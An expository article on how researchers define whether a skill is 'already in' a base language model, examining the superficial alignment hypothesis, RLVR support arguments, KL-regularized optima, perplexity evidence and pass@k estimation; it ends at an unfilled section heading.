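# Operational definitions of a pretraining ceiling on language model capability

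## What does it mean to say that a skill is already in a base model?

A pretraining ceiling is a proposed limit on what further training can add to a language model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which produces the base model. Post-training, or fine-tuning in the broad sense, then trains the base model to act as an assistant, write code or solve mathematical problems. Many researchers hold that post-training mostly draws out skills the base model already has (elicitation) and seldom adds new ones (teaching). On that view, pretraining sets the ceiling. Whether the view is correct depends on what "already has" means, and researchers define the phrase in very different ways. Some count any answer to which the base model assigns a probability above zero. Others require a correct answer within a few hundred attempts,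 or look for the answer in the model's internal activations.

The question matters in practice to developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can fine-tune published weights and, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, nobody can recall them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss for dangerous tasks before its release to estimate the ceiling on misuse. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a similar study of its Inkling models. If fine-tuning could never give a model skills it didn't already have, a developer could find that ceiling by examining the model without fine-tuning it.

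### From a prompt to a sampled answer

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the person running the model chooses. Lowering T concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly. For example, if there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2.

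A sampling procedure picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So the same weights can produce a given answer always, sometimes or never, depending on the sampling procedure and its settings.

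Nothing in this procedure requires a base model to answer a question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 served users badly partly because it was trained to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user wants. Given the prompt "What is 23 + 34?", a base model may continue with "57". It may also continue with another addition problem, because worksheets list one problem after another.

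### What post-training does to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on example answers, which makes similar answers more likely. Preference methods raise the probability of responses that people or other models rate above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers to a problem, and an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The update makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a single problem, the expected reward is the probability p that one sample solves it, so RLVR directly trains the model to increase p. However, RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one.

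Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the student can learn from text it would almost never have produced unaided. A ceiling is therefore much more natural to expect from RLVR than from distillation.

Current pipelines use several of these methods in sequence. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes the training of the open model family Olmo 3 as pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RLVR. The study counts one supervised stage as part of the "shared base" of the family's variants. Anyone testing for a ceiling therefore needs to state which checkpoint they mean by "base".

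### From superficial alignment to a bound on reasoning

The ceiling claim predates its best-known name. In 2022, OpenAI suggested that its fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that fine-tuning had little room to teach the model anything new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They reasoned that a rather small set of examples should then be enough to tune a pretrained model. To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses,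 without any reinforcement learning. Crowd workers compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They rated the tuned model's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

These results support the corollary more than the hypothesis. None of the five comparison systems was the untuned LLaMa, so the study measured how well the model performed after tuning on 1,000 examples, but not what it could do before. An early critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called the hypothesis vague and looked to the corollary for a way to refute it, objecting that the LIMA evidence included no benchmark tests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) likewise concluded that tuning with few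 examples, or with prompts alone, works to a degree but does not fully validate the hypothesis.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that supporters and critics of the hypothesis had been arguing over undefined words. Supporters pointed to how few examples, changed parameters or lines of prompt a model needs to adapt to a task. Critics took "having the knowledge" to mean that more fine-tuning should soon stop improving performance, and showed tasks on which performance keeps rising. Both observations can be true of the same model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task.

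By 2025 the claim had moved from style to reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem and concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They made an exception for distillation, which they think can introduce new reasoning patterns. Their claim covers a narrower range of training than the one in *LIMA*, but it is bolder about skills because it includes hard mathematics and programming as well as the style of a helpful reply.

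Researchers still disagree. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that short training runs mainly elicit latent ability, while sustained ones can add modest genuine gains. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared models' internal representations with their answers to questions such as whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. He calls his results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis for text representation, but post-training made some judgments considerably better and others worse. Post-training can thus preserve much of a model's internal representation while greatly changing its behavior, so conclusions about one do not carry over to the other.

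### The general form of the claim

All these positions fit one pattern. Let M be a base model, F a stated kind and budget of post-training, and D a definition of having a skill, so that D(M) is the set of skills M has under that definition. The ceiling claim is then:

For every model M′ that F can produce from M, skills(M′) ⊆ D(M).

A counterexample is a skill that M′ shows and that lies outside D(M). Nobody can look for one before fixing D and F.

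A small experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* shows that whether the ceiling claim holds can depend on the choice of D. The paper isolated 29 grade-school word problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong under greedy decoding and got right after reinforcement learning. It then drew 64 samples per problem from the base model. At least one sample was correct for every problem, and on average 23.5% of samples were correct. The 29 problems are therefore counterexamples to the ceiling claim if D(M) is the set of problems that greedy decoding solves, but not if D(M) is the set that the model solves within 64 samples. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) accordingly calls the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities ill-posed in the abstract, and asks instead what post-training can do from a measured starting state.

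The choice of F matters as much. Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from existing weights, and *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) treats the difference between the two as one of degree. With unlimited data and compute, F could amount to training a far stronger model that started from M's weights, and the ceiling claim would then fail under almost any sensible D. The claim is interesting only if F is bounded, for example to RLVR on a given problem set for a given number of steps.

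Some definitions are so broad that the claim that a skill is already in a base model becomes trivially true, and no experiment could count against it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces any particular twenty-token answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If any nonzero probability is enough for having a skill, UNIFORM can already prove every theorem whose proof fits into its output, and training could not enable it to prove any others.

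Defining a skill as present when the information about the answer is available leads to the same result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) observes that when a mathematical problem has a single answer, the question already determines it, so the answer adds no information in the strict information-theoretic sense. The model may still lack the ability to compute it.

Defining a "latent skill" as whatever fine-tuning later brings out is circular, because every success of fine-tuning then proves that the skill was latent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also measures dormant capability by performance after post-training, but it avoids the circularity by assigning rewards at random during that training and using correct answers only for evaluation. A skill that a model acquires only from feedback about correctness would therefore not count as dormant.

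At the other extreme, D(M) can be so narrow that the claim is trivially false. This happens if D(M) contains only what the base model does on its first attempt, with greedy decoding and only the question as its prompt. If the base model spoils a correct answer by continuing to write, a model that has merely learned to stop after the answer exceeds the ceiling. Hardly anyone who speaks of elicitation would accept that as a refutation.

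### Capability as success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin offer the most careful general account of what lies between these extremes. They start from an "operationalisation construct", which is a way of generating test cases for a skill, together with a condition for success on each. For adding two-digit numbers, a test case is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives their sum. A construct can be a poor test of a skill. For example, testing a person on vases from one Chinese dynasty is a poor way to measure how well they spot forgeries from another.

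Next they define a language model as the function from tokens to logits, and treat everything around it, namely the tokenizer, temperature, sampling procedure and prompt, as background conditions. They describe this boundary as largely a convention, and defend it because evaluators do vary these conditions while speaking of the same model. This matters for the ceiling claim because a failure at one temperature or with one prompt does not show that the model lacks a skill, since other conditions might have brought it out.

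As Harding and Sharadin reconstruct it, the usual view among practitioners is that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. They find this too generous, because it includes a model that has memorised the answers to a test, and one that is told to reply "57" to everything and then asked for 23 + 34. They propose that a model can do X if there are background conditions in which, reliably across test cases, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at doing X. They say for short that such a model "tries" to do X, without ascribing a will to it.

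They also give a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. The instruction to reply "57" fails because the output stays the same when 24 replaces 23. UNIFORM also fails. With a fixed random seed, its output doesn't depend on the numbers, and with fresh seeds, it changes even when the prompt doesn't. The evaluator discards outputs that are not attempts and computes the success rate on the rest.

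On this account, whether a system that merely continues text has attempted a task is a fact about its output under a given prompt. When a base model answers one sum with another sum, it has continued a worksheet, and the output is no evidence that it cannot add. If several solved sums precede the question, the most likely continuation becomes the correct total. Harding and Sharadin read such few-shot prompts as a way to get a model to try. In their view, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning work differently, by raising the chance of success in an attempt the model would have made anyway.

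Ignoring lucky hits, we can therefore write the success probability as p = a × s, where a is the share of outputs that are attempts and s is the success rate among attempts. Suppose p is 4% for a base model and 80% after fine-tuning. Two different changes could produce these same scores. If a rose from 5% to 100% while s stayed at 80%, fine-tuning elicited a skill. If a stayed at 100% while s rose from 4% to 80%, fine-tuning taught a skill, or at least made a very unreliable one reliable.

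For hard problems, the two factors are difficult to separate. Web text includes wrong solutions, so a base model's wrong answer may be a failed attempt at the problem or a faithful continuation of a page that contains a wrong solution. Under both explanations, we would expect the output to depend on the problem's numbers but not its wording. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone may not settle such questions and that an evaluator may have to examine the model's internal computation.

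They also discuss a difficult case in which training suppresses a behaviour so completely that the model never attempts it. The conditional "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, although most people would say the model lacks the ability. One solution is to require that the action be practically available to the model, and they propose measuring availability by the probability the model gives to the outputs that carry out the action. How much probability is enough remains open.

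They hold that fine-tuning produces a new model, whose successes are not successes of the old one. But if fine-tuning with very little compute is enough to produce reliable success, they count that as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

### Four choices in every definition

Harding and Sharadin's account leaves an evaluator with several choices to make before measuring the set D(M). The first is whether to count a skill as a single problem, a task such as grade-school arithmetic, or a particular path of reasoning to an answer. A fine-tuned model can raise its average on a task while no longer solving some problems that the base model sometimes solved, and it can use new reasoning to reach an answer that the base model already reached. *Primitives and Paths* distinguishes whole solutions from their elementary steps, and a base model may be capable of every step while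 almost never producing the whole solution.

Saying that a skill is in a base model also requires a success criterion. An answer key accepts a correct number at the end of faulty reasoning and may reject a correct solution in an unexpected format. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if it passes only outputs that meet the intended goal, and complete if it passes all of them. An unsound test credits the base model with skills it lacks, which makes the ceiling claim harder to refute. An incomplete test can miss skills the model has because of how its answers are formatted, so fine-tuning that only corrects the format appears to teach those skills.

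The answer also depends on what help the model is allowed, which could be solved examples in the prompt, tools, a selector that picks the best of many outputs, or a probe that reads internal activations. Researchers differ sharply on this. Yue and colleagues withheld solved examples from the base models and used the same bare prompt before and after training, so that the examples could not confound the comparison. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions in which it does best. Their rule credits the base model with more, but it needs a limit, because a prompt can contain so much instruction that the model learns the skill from the prompt.

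Finally, the budget may be a number of samples, a length of output, or an amount of data or compute for fine-tuning. *From Grind to Grasp* defines capability as the targets that a system can reach within given budgets of work and bounds on input. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples, and their argument relies on the base models' success within 128 or 1,024 samples, which is feasible for a laboratory.

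## Is it enough that the base model gives a correct answer some probability?

The broadest definition counts a skill as present if the base model gives at least one correct output a probability above zero. This definition depends on the model's support, the set of all outputs with positive probability. Papers on reinforcement learning often define the ceiling this way because training can't reward an output the model can never produce. But when a language model samples from its full softmax distribution, its support contains every string of tokens.

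### Why no string has a probability of zero

The exponentials in the softmax formula are always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step, however low its logit. The product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole answer, is therefore positive too. (A computer may round a tiny value down to zero, but that depends on its number format.)

This argument doesn't depend on training, so it applies even to UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces a particular 200-token solution with a probability of (10⁻⁵)²⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A machine drawing 10¹⁸ such texts every second since the Big Bang would have drawn fewer than 10³⁶, and its chance of having produced the solution would be below 10⁻⁹⁶⁴. Yet under this definition every model has every skill that text can express,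 which makes the ceiling claim trivially true.

Whether a model gives a correct answer any probability can depend on the decoding setting. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold p, and gives every other token a probability of zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives an example from GPT-2. After the words "My name", the model gives "is" a probability of 0.96. If p is 0.95, "is" is the only token kept, so the model cannot produce "My name was".

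Truncation also makes the ceiling claim easy to refute. If a solution needs a token with a probability of 3%, a 95% cutoff may exclude it. If training raises that probability to 10%, the cutoff must include the token, because the other tokens together hold only 90%. The solution has then entered the support, although few people would say the model has learned a new skill. Yue and colleagues evaluated their models with a 95% cutoff, so a definition based on strict support would give a different result under their settings than under full sampling.

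### The optimum of KL-regularized training

A more technical argument for the ceiling starts from the training objective. Many methods reward good outputs and penalize the model for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[q(y) / p₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from the trained model. Here p₀(y) is the probability of y under the base model and q(y) its probability after training. For a given prompt, training seeks the distribution q that maximizes

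Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)],

where R(y) is the reward and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β (log[q(y) / p₀(y)] + 1) − λ = 0,

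and solving for q(y) gives

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z collects the terms that do not depend on y. The optimum multiplies each base probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Zero times any factor is zero, so training cannot leave the base model's support. With rewards of 0 and 1, all correct answers get the same factor and keep their proportions to one another.

We can learn little about practice from the formula because the factor can be enormous. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of success, p / (1 − p), by exp(1/β). At β = 0.05 the factor is about 490 million, which turns a success probability of one in a million into 99.8%. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, describe 0.001 as the current standard for the penalty coefficient. Implementations scale the reward and penalty terms differently,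 but setting β = 0.001 in the formula gives a factor of about 10⁴³⁴. The optimal model would then reliably solve a problem that the base model solves with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. When Yue and colleagues compared RLVR algorithms, they removed the penalty altogether. Without it, every distribution confined to correct answers is optimal, regardless of the base model.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state support preservation as a theorem about RLVR. They derive from it that, as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's chance of solving a problem cannot exceed the base model's. If both models use softmax, both chances approach 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. They acknowledge that softmax makes every output possible and that the theorem's conditions rarely hold in practice.

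### Can training reinforce what it never samples?

The limits of sampling give a better reason to expect a ceiling. RLVR is usually on-policy, so the model learns only from outputs it has just generated. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, draws a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every response fails, all rewards are equal and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Yue and colleagues drew eight responses per problem. At a success probability of 10⁻⁴, about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a correct response. They add that most departures from the base model's usual outputs are nonsense, which training then makes even less likely.

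In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on an artificial task. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation, "life is like a box of chocolates" and its continuation. Qwen2-7B, which produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The models differ in size and generation, so this comparison does not locate a threshold. In a more informative test, the researchers changed the starting probability by fine-tuning the models beforehand. Models first trained to produce the quotation quickly learned to do so reliably, while those trained to avoid it failed completely.

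In the same paper, Clay and colleagues find that the limit depends on an all-or-nothing reward. They also tried a reward based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn an output into the target. An output slightly closer to the quotation then gets a slightly higher reward, so training can approach the target through intermediate texts that the model does sample. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and correct reward can teach behaviour that the base model had a negligible chance of producing.

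Even with all-or-nothing rewards, on-policy training can raise the probability of answers the model has never sampled, because all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights. Reinforcing a correct answer to one problem therefore changes the probabilities of answers to others. The proof of support preservation in *The Invisible Leash* does not account for this. It argues that an output with zero probability is never sampled, contributes nothing to the gradient and therefore stays at zero. That would hold if the model were a table with a separate entry for each output.

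Prakash and Buvanesh observed this effect in a search task. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph, and the model must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. On graphs with ten branches of length ten, their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never produced a correct path during training. Ordinary RLVR therefore failed, as did three methods designed to give more feedback or encourage more varied attempts. When half of the training problems were easier graphs, with five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the hard ones too with ordinary RLVR. A model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones.

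Transfer of this kind depends on what the easier problems teach. Graphs with two branches of length five did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of length two did not help either, because the model could solve them by looking up the endpoint in the list of connections. The on-policy argument therefore soundly explains why training on a single problem may stall, but it does not establish a ceiling for training on a set of problems. Whether the successful run taught a skill depends on what counts as a skill. The model learned to solve particular hard graphs, but it could already sometimes search easier ones.

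### What the perplexity test measures

Yue and colleagues offer more direct evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. They use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens (T is a length here and not the temperature),

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where x is the problem and yₜ is token number t. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted each token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 corresponds to an average uncertainty like that of a coin toss at every token.

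Yue and colleagues picked two problems at random from AIME24, a set of 30 questions from a difficult American school competition. For each problem, they drew 16 responses from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from a version trained with RLVR. They also collected eight responses from OpenAI's o1 for comparison. The base model's perplexities on the RLVR responses were similar to the lower perplexities it gave its own responses. They concluded that the base model was highly likely to generate the trained model's responses, and they cite this as evidence that all the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model.

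The conclusion does not follow from the measurement, because perplexity is an average per token. The probability of an exact text of T tokens is perplexity⁻ᵀ. A 5,000-token response with a perplexity of 1.2 therefore has a probability of 1.2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹⁶, so in practice the base model will never generate that text again.

This number does not show that the base model lacks the skill either. Any one of its own responses with that length and perplexity is just as improbable. A correct solution can use different wording, variable names or intermediate steps, and the success probability p is the sum of the probabilities of all correct texts. If there were 10³⁹⁵ correct texts, each with a probability of 10⁻³⁹⁶, the base model would solve the problem in one attempt out of ten. If there were only 10³⁰⁰, it would effectively never solve it, even though the perplexity of the sampled responses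 would be the same.

Averaging can also hide the step that matters most. Suppose a proof depends on one unexpected idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million. In a response of 5,000 tokens, that single token raises the perplexity from 1.200 to about 1.203. The rest of the text may be routine algebra that any model trained on mathematics predicts well. Low perplexity shows that the base model predicts most of the trained model's text well, but it doesn't show whether the base model would find the solution.

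Comparing the models token by token avoids some of this averaging. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where the next-token probabilities of base and trained models differed strongly. With DAPO, one RLVR method, only about 5% of the trained model's preferred tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%. With another, SimpleRL, almost none did. RLVR therefore seems mostly to favor continuations that were already plausible under the base model. But a long sequence of individually plausible tokens can still be very improbable. If a solution required a particular choice at 100 positions, each with a base probability of 10%, the combination would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Measuring how often the base model succeeds therefore requires sampling complete answers and checking them.

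### Replacing zero with a threshold

Wu and colleagues fix the definition by replacing zero with a small cutoff ε. They define a model's "empirical support" as the set of correct outputs y with p(y) > ε, and give 10⁻⁴ as an example value of ε. RLVR expands the empirical support if it raises the probability of a correct output from below ε to above it, and shrinks the support if it does the reverse. This makes the ceiling claim falsifiable, since a single expansion would refute it.

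Taken literally, however, the definition applies the cutoff to single texts. At a perplexity of 1.2, no text longer than about 50 tokens has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Almost every long solution would therefore lie outside the empirical support of both models, even on problems that they solve every time. Applying the cutoff to p, the summed probability of all correct outputs, avoids this problem. The experiments in *The Invisible Leash* do this in effect, because they count the problems that each model solves at least once in a fixed number of samples.

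Wu and colleagues also give a theorem for the thresholded version. It bounds the probability of an output from below the cutoff after an update, provided that the KL divergence from the base model was at most δ. Without deliberate exploration, the bound is exp(1/β) × (ε + √(2δ)) in the notation used above. Even ignoring the first factor, which is always greater than 1, a divergence of just 0.01 gives a bound of about 14%. Keeping √(2δ) as low as 10⁻⁴ would require a divergence of 5 × 10⁻⁹, which would leave the model practically unchanged. The theorem therefore allows large expansions, and experiments are needed to determine whether they occur.

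The choice of ε remains a convention. Wu and colleagues tie it to the number of samples k, so that a correct answer with probability above ε should appear within k attempts. A laboratory that draws 10,000 samples will then credit the same base model with more skills than one that draws 100. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cutoffs on the probability of solving a problem. The model counts as incapable below ε and capable above a higher value δ, and the problems in between form an unstable frontier. This keeps lucky answers from counting as stable skills, but it requires choosing two cutoffs instead of one.

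*The Coverage Principle* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a graded measure of how often an output from a desired distribution is at least N times less probable under the model than under that distribution. The paper shows that best-of-n selection can succeed only if this is rare, which it calls good coverage, but notes that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are unknown. It also describes a weaker version that compares only the probabilities of final answers. This avoids the problem that a solution can be worded in countless ways, but it also counts correct answers with faulty reasoning.

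### Accessible support and its four regimes

Li and Liu propose a broader repair. They call the behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets its "accessible support". Post-training elicits a capability if it makes behaviour within this set more reliable, and creates one if it expands the set. They distinguish four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation:** The base model already behaves in the desired way under ordinary sampling, and the training examples cover that behaviour well. Training stabilizes it, as often happens with answer formats and style.
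- **Tail reweighting:** The behaviour is rare, but it appears with enough samples. Training can make it common and produce a large jump in benchmark scores without extending the model's reach.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery:** Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps that ordinary sampling cannot reliably sustain. Search, rewards for partial progress or tools can make the whole path reachable.
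- **Unsupported:** The base model offers nothing for training to select or reinforce, so progress needs new information or a different learning process.

A calculation shows why Li and Liu separate barriers from tails. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the base model has a 1% chance of getting each one right. It then produces the full solution with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. But if a checker can recognise each correct step, a search can keep that step and continue from it. The search needs about 100 attempts per step, or 1,000 in total, without any change to the base model's probabilities.

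The calculation also shows that the definition is ambiguous. Li and Liu include search and optimization among the budgets that determine what is accessible. If the budget allows step-by-step search, the solution was accessible before training, and training that makes it reliable only elicits it, whereas if the budget allows only sampling whole answers, the same training creates a capability. Including optimization is even riskier, because with a large enough training budget, anything that training achieves was already accessible. Li and Liu define the fourth regime by a base probability of zero, but softmax never gives exactly zero, so in practice this regime also needs a cutoff.

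Li and Liu acknowledge that accessible support is a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it, and that it depends on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget. Their regimes help explain why two training runs with equal gains may differ in kind. To use these regimes to test a ceiling claim, a researcher would have to fix the number of samples and the permitted forms of search before training, then show that the base model fails within those limits and the trained model succeeds.

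## What does success within k samples measure?

Most researchers who need a finite limit fix a number of samples, k, and ask whether at least one of the k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample and the samples are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The pass@k of a benchmark is the average of this number over its problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the metric to test Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. They wrote 164 Python problems with unit tests, and Codex solved 28.8% of them with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They give p for three of the problems: 0.9 for adding 1 to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for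 decoding text that a function has encoded by rotating its characters in groups of three. By the formula, 100 samples have a 39% chance of solving the third problem and almost certainly solve the first two, so pass@100 does not distinguish between those two, although p is about five times higher for the first.

The choice of k matters most for problems that the model rarely solves:

| Success probability p | k = 1 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
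|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 72.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0024 | 0.24% | 26.5% | 91.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

A researcher will usually conclude that the model cannot solve the problem in the middle row after drawing 128 samples, but that it can after drawing 1,024. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on three of their mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on two harder ones, so the base models had eight times as many attempts at each of the harder problems.

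### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Since p is unknown, an evaluator draws n samples, counts the c correct ones and estimates pass@k from n and c. The obvious method is to put c/n in place of p in the formula. Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. The estimate is too low on average, because an underestimate of p raises (1 − p)ᵏ by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. They use instead

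1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. For example, if one of four samples is correct and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and three of them contain the correct sample. The estimate is 50%, whereas the obvious method gives 1 − 0.75² = 44%.

The estimator needs at least k samples per problem, and more samples make it much less noisy. With exactly k samples (n = k), it equals 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k on each curve, so the last point of a curve is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, a single correct answer among 1,024 samples can raise that share by 3.3 percentage points.

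Averaging over problems loses more information. A pass@128 of 50% could mean that every problem has a p of about 0.0054, or that the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With more samples, the model would soon solve nearly every problem in the first case but no additional problems in the second. Values at other k help distinguish the two cases, but even a complete curve would show only how many problems have each value of p, not which problems those are. A ceiling claim is about a set of skills, so testing it requires the counts for each problem.

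### What zero successes show

If all n samples fail, the largest p compatible with this result at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this p is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Zero successes in 128 samples are compatible with any p up to about 2.3%, and zero in 1,024 with any p up to 0.29%. Showing that p is below one in a million would take about three million consecutive failures, and no number of failures can show that p is zero.

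*Don't Pass@k* (2025) discusses a Bayesian alternative, which treats capability as an unknown success probability p and reports the remaining uncertainty about it. If all values of p are equally plausible beforehand, 128 failures give almost the same upper limit, 2.3%, and an average estimate of 0.8%. Someone who expects p to be near zero for most hard problems would get lower figures.

A model can also fail every sample on a problem by chance, then solve it when sampled again. Suppose 1,000 problems each have p = 0.0024. After 128 samples per problem, about 735 would show no success, and a second round of 128 from the same model would solve about 195 of those. If the second round came from a fine-tuned model instead, a researcher could easily mistake these 195 successes for new skills. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, avoids this by using one set of base-model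 samples to classify the problems and a separate set to measure the base model's pass@k.

### Where researchers put the cutoff

A definition based on p instead of a single count of successes needs a cutoff on p. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses two cutoffs, 0.023 and 0.125. The lower one comes from the rule of three with 128 samples (3/128), and a model below it counts as incapable. At the upper one, eight samples contain one correct answer on average.

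The rule of three implies that if 128 samples all fail, p is probably below 0.023, but it doesn't justify assuming that 128 samples will all fail whenever p is below 0.023. At p = 0.02, at least one of 128 samples succeeds 92% of the time. The same error affects the paper's example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time, so that p is about 0.0024. According to the paper, 128 samples would contain no success, but the chance of at least one is over 25%. The upper cutoff is also weaker than it may seem, because at p = 1/8 all eight samples fail about a third of the time.

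Zhou sorts problems into four regimes by the base model's behaviour:

- **Solved-easy:** p is above 0.6.
- **Reachable:** p is between 0.1 and 0.6.
- **Boundary:** p is below 0.1, but pass@256 is above 40%.
- **Out of reach:** pass@256 is 40% or less, which corresponds to a p of about 0.002 or less.

The problem whose p is 0.0024 is a boundary problem here, so the base model can find a solution by repeated sampling. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* counts the same problem as beyond the model. Wu and colleagues' example cutoff of 10⁻⁴ would place it well within the model's abilities.

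Zhou says that the thresholds are "not fundamental constants". The lowest one is also less precise than it looks, because the labels come from 256 samples per problem. If one sample is correct, the estimated p is 1/256 and the formula gives a pass@256 of 63%, compared with 0% if none is correct. So in practice, a problem counts as out of reach if none of its 256 samples was correct.

A cutoff is easier to defend if it follows from what someone plans to do with the model. For RLVR, the relevant quantity is the number of samples training will draw. Zhou calculates that a group of eight samples contains at least one success 57% of the time at p = 0.1, but only 1.6% of the time at p = 0.002. If training visits a problem 20 times with eight samples each, it will more likely than not miss a solution whose p is below about 0.4%. This gives a reason for a particular cutoff, although p can change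 during the run as the model learns from other problems.

None of these cutoffs is high enough for a user who gets one answer and cannot check it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) also estimates Passᵏ, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.9, all ten out of ten succeed only 35% of the time.

### The coverage profile

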